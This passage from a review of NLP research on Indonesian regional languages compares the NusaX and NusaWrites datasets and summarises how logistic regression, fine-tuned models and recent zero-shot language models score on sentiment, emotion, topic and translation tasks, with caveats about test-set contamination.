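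A more basic weakness is that the list is the same for every language. People all over Indonesia eat Indomie and ride in minibuses, so these words can show that a text comes from Indonesia but not that it is Madurese or Sundanese. The list can also miss a people's own food. *Rendang* is a Minangkabau dish, but the word occurs only 4 times in the Minangkabau paragraphs and 27 times in the Javanese ones, probably because the Minangkabau word is *randang*, which is not on the list.

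A separate list for each people would be a much better test. The Madurese list might include terms for bull racing, for which Madura is famous. Cahyawijaya and colleagues have released the texts, so someone who knows the languages could make such lists and count the words.

### Small language models

In another test, Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on each corpus and measured how well it predicted the text of NusaX. Each model had two layers and about 5.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

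NusaWrites compares the corpora twice, once using the same number of tokens from each and once using the full corpora. Models trained on the translations or the paragraphs generally had much lower perplexity than those trained on Wikipedia. With equal amounts of text, the translations did slightly better than the paragraphs.

The choice of test text favours the translations, because NusaX also consists of posts and reviews translated from Indonesian. Cahyawijaya and colleagues say they expected the translations to do better for this reason. The choice put Wikipedia at a disadvantage, since encyclopedia articles are poor preparation for predicting restaurant reviews. The result shows which corpus is most useful for software that handles informal posts. The team would have needed a test set that was neither translated nor similar to any of the three corpora, such as transcribed conversation,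 to learn which corpus best represents the language as people use it.

The paragraphs' disadvantage was smaller with the full corpora, where they supplied far more text. The extra text may not have taken more work per word. Based on the average length of the Javanese texts, a translator who met the weekly target produced about 11,000 words, and a writer about 11,000 to 18,000. If their hours were similar, writing paragraphs yielded at least as much text per hour, which is a practical argument for it even if the text is no better word for word.

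### A later test with short stories

*Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) compared ways of collecting text in Javanese and Sundanese. People judged the results. Koto had also worked on NusaWrites. The texts were very short stories, each with four opening sentences followed by a right ending and a wrong one. In one Sundanese example, a man goes to weed his rice field, and the story includes how many days after planting each weeding takes place.

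Native speakers wrote 600 stories in each language on 12 cultural topics, including food, weddings, farming and death. Six language models wrote stories on the same topics. For the translations, Pranida and colleagues ran 500 existing Indonesian stories through Google Translate. Native speakers then corrected the results and replaced names, buildings and foods with local ones. Two native speakers rated 50 stories from each source in each language, and a story counted as culturally relevant only if both agreed.

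| Source of the stories | Culturally relevant, Sundanese | Culturally relevant, Javanese | MATTR, Sundanese | MATTR, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 96% | 66% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Corrected machine translation | 14% | 18% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 68% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 74% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mixtral | 4% | 6% | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Writing and translation were nearly equal in lexical diversity, as in NusaWrites. But human raters found the original writing far more culturally relevant, even though the correctors had deliberately made the translations more local. Human ratings also measure relevance more directly than counting words like *angkot*, so this result supports original writing more strongly than anything in NusaWrites.

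The topics were different, though. The native speakers and the models worked from a list of cultural subjects, while the translations kept the subjects of the Indonesian stories. Given the same topics as the native speakers and a few examples, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two models from 2024, scored about as high as they did, which suggests that the choice of topics mattered a great deal. With only 50 stories per source, the differences in Javanese among the two models and the native speakers are too small to mean much.

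Native writers still did better than GPT-4o in other ways. Raters judged all their stories correct and gave them full marks for fluency, whereas only 80% of GPT-4o's Sundanese stories were correct. But the topic list, rather than writing itself, could plausibly explain why the written stories had more local content than the translations. Translating Indonesian stories about weddings and rice farming, and rating them alongside the others, would show how much of the gap remains.

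## How well language models handle the two datasets

### Tasks and scores

NusaX has two tasks: three-label sentiment analysis and machine translation between any two of its 12 languages. Winata and colleagues split each language's 1,000 sentences into 500 for training, 100 for validation (choosing settings before the final test) and 400 for testing.

NusaWrites has six tasks. Three use the translated texts: sentiment classification with two labels, emotion classification with five, and machine translation. The other three use the native paragraphs and involve classifying their topic (one of eight, such as sports or religion), emotion (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, shame or surprise) and rhetorical type (such as narration or persuasion).

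Every task except translation is scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of texts belonging under that label that the model finds, and it is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 is the average over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A program that called every NusaX test sentence negative would be right 153 times out of 400, or 38%, but its macro-F1 would be 18 because it would score zero on the other two labels.

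For translation, the score is BLEU, which gives no credit for near misses. Minangkabau *tarandam* and Indonesian *terendam* ("flooded") count as entirely different words.

### Simple methods and fine-tuned models on NusaX

In 2022 Winata and colleagues compared simple methods with fine-tuned language models. The simple methods, such as logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM), learn only which words go with which label in the training sentences. Fine-tuning takes an existing language model and trains it further on examples of one task. The models they fine-tuned included IndoBERT, which was trained on Indonesian text, and XLM-R, which was trained on many languages.

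| Language | Logistic regression | SVM | IndoBERT Large | XLM-R Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 74.7 | 78.7 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| English | 75.9 | 75.0 | 87.3 | 92.6 |
| Javanese | 73.7 | 71.3 | 85.6 | 84.2 |
| Minangkabau | 74.8 | 76.7 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Toba Batak | 76.3 | 76.7 | 74.0 | 65.5 |
| Buginese | 77.2 | 77.2 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| Average of all 12 languages | 75.4 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

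The simple methods score about the same in every language because they have no earlier training to draw on in any of them. The fine-tuned models' scores depend on how much of their earlier training carries over, and in Toba Batak and Buginese too little did for them to match the simple methods. With 400 test sentences, a gap of two or three points may be due to chance, but the 11-point gap between the SVM and XLM-R Large in Toba Batak is too large for chance to explain.

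The overall average overstates how well the fine-tuned models handle the local languages, because it includes Indonesian and English. For the ten local languages alone, the published scores average 78.3 for IndoBERT Large, 77.6 for XLM-R Large and 75.5 for logistic regression.

### Training on related languages

Winata and colleagues also tested whether a language needs training data of its own. They trained XLM-R Large on eleven of the languages and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this for each language. The average score was 80.03, compared with 80.04 when they trained only on the test language and 81.64 when they trained on all twelve.

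The averages are equal, but the results for individual languages differ widely. With training data only from the other eleven languages, scores rose from 74.9 to 78.5 for Madurese and from 65.5 to 68.8 for Toba Batak, but fell from 70.0 to 63.7 for Buginese. The comparison also favours training on other languages, because eleven languages supply eleven times as many training sentences, though these are the same 500 sentences in different languages.

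Family relationship only partly explains how well training on one language transfers to others. Training XLM-R on a single language and testing it on all of them gave average scores of 70 to 75 for most training languages, with Buginese and Toba Batak the exceptions. English also worked well, although it is unrelated to the local languages, probably because XLM-R's original training data included so much of it. A good source language may therefore be one the model already handles well, even if it isn't a close relative.

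### What copying the original sentence shows

Sentences left untranslated score about 18 BLEU for Minangkabau and 3 for Buginese. These scores come entirely from names, numbers and words spelled the same as in Indonesian. They therefore roughly measure how close each language is to Indonesian, but they understate the closeness of Minangkabau, where many words differ by only a letter or two.

They also roughly indicate how well a trained system will do. Trained on 500 sentence pairs, an older type of system that learns matching phrases scored 60.6 from Minangkabau into Indonesian but only 15.2 from Buginese. IndoBART, a fine-tuned Indonesian model, scored 58.4 and 12.6. None of the three systems that Winata and colleagues compared averaged more than 7.5 when translating into English. Even where scores were high, the systems often copied or mistranslated rare words.

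### Simple methods and language models on NusaWrites

In 2023, Cahyawijaya and colleagues added a third approach, zero-shot prompting, which means giving a model an instruction for a task but no examples. They used BLOOMZ and mT0, two families of multilingual models from 2022. The table gives the best score for each approach, averaged over languages.

| Task | Simple methods | Fine-tuned models | Zero-shot models |
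|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, native paragraphs | 78.2 | 67.4 | 22.0 |
| Topic, native paragraphs | 87.7 | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Rhetorical type, native paragraphs | 45.4 | 51.9 | 12.8 |
| Emotion, translated texts | 56.2 | 57.8 | 30.4 |
| Sentiment, translated texts | 76.0 | 79.1 | 65.1 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 25.0 | 30.9 | 6.3 |

The zero-shot models did very badly. Random guessing among seven emotions would score about 14, and the best of these models reached 22.

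Fine-tuned models had the best score on four of the six tasks in NusaWrites: rhetorical type, translated emotion, translated sentiment and translation. On ChrF++, however, a translation measure that also counts matching character sequences, the older phrase-based system won. NusaWrites concludes that fine-tuned models also failed to beat the simple methods, which is too strong for the overall scores. It fits the results for individual languages better, because fine-tuned models lost to simple methods in most of them. They won mainly in Javanese and Sundanese, which were in the models' original training text, and in Betawi and Minangkabau, which are close to Indonesian.

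Logistic regression's 11-point lead on paragraph emotion may be partly due to the subtopics assigned to the writers. Many of the angry paragraphs may mention traffic jams, for example, and a program that counts words could then often find the right label from the subject alone. It is harder to tell from a paragraph's words whether it is meant to persuade or to explain, and the simple methods fell behind on that task.

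### More training text and harder tasks

One response to these results was to train a model on more text in the local languages. *NusaBERT* continued IndoBERT's training on web text and Wikipedia articles in 13 languages and added 1,511 word pieces to its vocabulary. The larger version averaged 82.6 on NusaX. It scored 82.5 in Madurese, up from IndoBERT Large's 77.2, although the added text contained no Madurese. In Buginese it scored only 73.4, still below logistic regression. The added text included Buginese, but it came from the Wikipedia edition full of articles about French communes.

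The gains on NusaWrites were uneven. The larger model had the highest scores so far on both translated classification tasks (61.4 for emotion and 79.5 for sentiment) and on rhetorical type (53.1). Logistic regression remained ahead on topic and on paragraph emotion, where the larger model scored 71.8.

Sentiment and emotion labels test only a small part of what people do with language. *LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) covers six tasks in Indonesian and 19 local languages: reading comprehension, answering questions without a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, causal reasoning, questions about culture, and translation. Professional translators translated the Indonesian text into the local languages, with separate formal and casual versions for Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. Aji had previously worked on both NusaX and NusaWrites.

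Aji and Cohn tested models up to Gemini 2.5, Google's 2025 model family. The models generally did worse in the local languages than in Indonesian, and those built for Indonesia or Southeast Asia had no clear advantage over general ones. Models did well in Musi and Banjarese, which have far fewer speakers than Javanese or Sundanese, so number of speakers was a poor guide to performance. In Javanese, every model did better on everyday Ngoko than on polite Krama in all tasks. Sundanese and Madurese showed no such pattern, perhaps because their speakers use the formal levels more often, including online. NusaX and NusaWrites don't separate these levels, so a weakness in Krama may not show up in a model's Javanese score.

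### Current models on the translated texts

In October 2026, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues published *Does System One Transfer?*, the most detailed test of recent models on these datasets. They used all 12 languages of NusaX and the seven languages of NusaTranslation that have a translation of every text. They mainly tested Jev, a cheap commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a label and a probability instead of writing an answer. They registered their hypotheses before opening the test data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

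Jev and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were tested on the full test sets. Three Claude and three GPT models were tested on samples of 100 sentences per language from NusaX and 200 from each NusaTranslation task, to save money. All eight worked zero-shot, from English instructions. The table gives macro-F1 on the samples, with two fine-tuned models for comparison.

| Model | NusaX sentiment | Translated sentiment | Translated emotion |
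|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 77.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86.7 | 86.6 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 84.3 | 84.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.2 | 83.0 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.4 | 82.1 | 66.0 |
| Jev | 78.3 | 78.3 | 64.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 62.7 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 79.7 | 82.8 | 66.6 |
| IndoBERT, fine-tuned | 80.7 | 82.4 | 65.9 |

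Five of the models now beat fine-tuned ones without seeing any examples. The best zero-shot score on translated emotion has risen from 30.4 in 2023 to 77.0. The languages and test samples differ somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the increase.

These averages can hide a language in which a model does badly. On the full NusaX test, Jev scored 87.1 in Javanese and 51.4 in Buginese. Logistic regression overtook Jev in Buginese after training on just 25 labelled sentences. Fadli and colleagues report that in the other nine local languages, logistic regression did not match Jev even with 500 sentences, but they counted a match only if the lower end of logistic regression's margin of error reached Jev's score. With 500 sentences, its average score was also higher than Jev's in Acehnese, Toba Batak and Madurese.

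Fadli and colleagues found that Jev was still more often right when a sentence shared more character sequences with its Indonesian original, even after they allowed for the language and the difficulty of the sentence. In NusaX, an increase of one standard deviation in this overlap raised the odds of a correct answer by about 39%, which would take a 75% chance of being right to about 81%.

They then gave Jev the Indonesian original instead of the local-language sentence. Accuracy rose significantly in seven of the ten local languages of NusaX, with a gain of 37.2 percentage points in Buginese. It also rose significantly in all seven languages on the translated emotion data, but in only three on the translated sentiment data. They ran this test only on Jev, so it does not show how much the stronger models would gain.

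Real Buginese messages don't come with a human-written Indonesian version, so Fadli and colleagues also tried machine translation into Indonesian, using a small version of Meta's NLLB model. This raised Jev's accuracy by 11.7 points in Buginese but lowered it in six of the 13 combinations of dataset and language they tried. Translation errors seem to have lowered accuracy more than the Indonesian wording raised it in languages Jev already handled well.

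### Labels from Indonesian and public test sets

Models may not score higher on the Indonesian originals only because they understand Indonesian better. The translations keep the labels of the Indonesian sentences, so if a translator turned an angry tweet into a sad one, a model that understood both versions would be marked wrong on the translation and right on the original. Having native speakers label a few hundred translations without seeing the originals would show how often this happens.

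Newer models may also have been trained on the test answers. NusaX has been public since 2022 and NusaTranslation since 2023, and the labelled Indonesian texts they were translated from are older. Fadli and colleagues acknowledge the risk for NusaX and point out that their conclusions also hold on the more recent NusaTranslation. This is weak reassurance, since a model released in 2026 could easily have been trained on both.

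Jev's low score in Buginese is better evidence that it had not simply memorised the NusaX labels, because the labels are the same for every language. But a model that had seen only the Indonesian originals could still benefit most on translations that resemble them, which would explain part of the overlap effect. Such exposure has probably inflated the scores of the Claude and GPT models by an unknown amount, although memorisation is unlikely to account for most of the progress since 2023.

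Altering the test sentences is one way to reduce the problem. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes 200 pairs made from Indonesian NusaX test sentences, in which the sentiment should flip between negative and positive. A model that relied on a memorised label would get the altered sentence wrong. Native speakers would need to write or check similar pairs in the local languages.

### Scores on the native paragraphs

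Fadli and colleagues did not test the native paragraphs. The recent scores on them come from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *MMTEB* (2025), a large collection of tests for such models, includes the paragraph emotion task. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 62.2 on it for Google's model, up from the 56.4 that *Gemini Embedding* (2025) reported for the previous version. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports 45.1 for a smaller Google model.

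These scores can't be compared with the higher 78.2 that logistic regression achieved in 2023, because the tests are too different. As *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) explains, the MMTEB procedure trains a simple classifier on the embeddings of only 8 to 16 examples per label. For seven emotions, that is 56 to 112 paragraphs.

The same three models scored 85.3, 80.3 and 68.9 on NusaX sentiment. Choosing among seven emotions is harder than choosing among three sentiments in any kind of text, so the comparison doesn't show that native writing is harder for the models than translated text. No chat model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on the native paragraphs, and Fadli and colleagues warn against assuming that their results apply to spontaneous writing in these languages.
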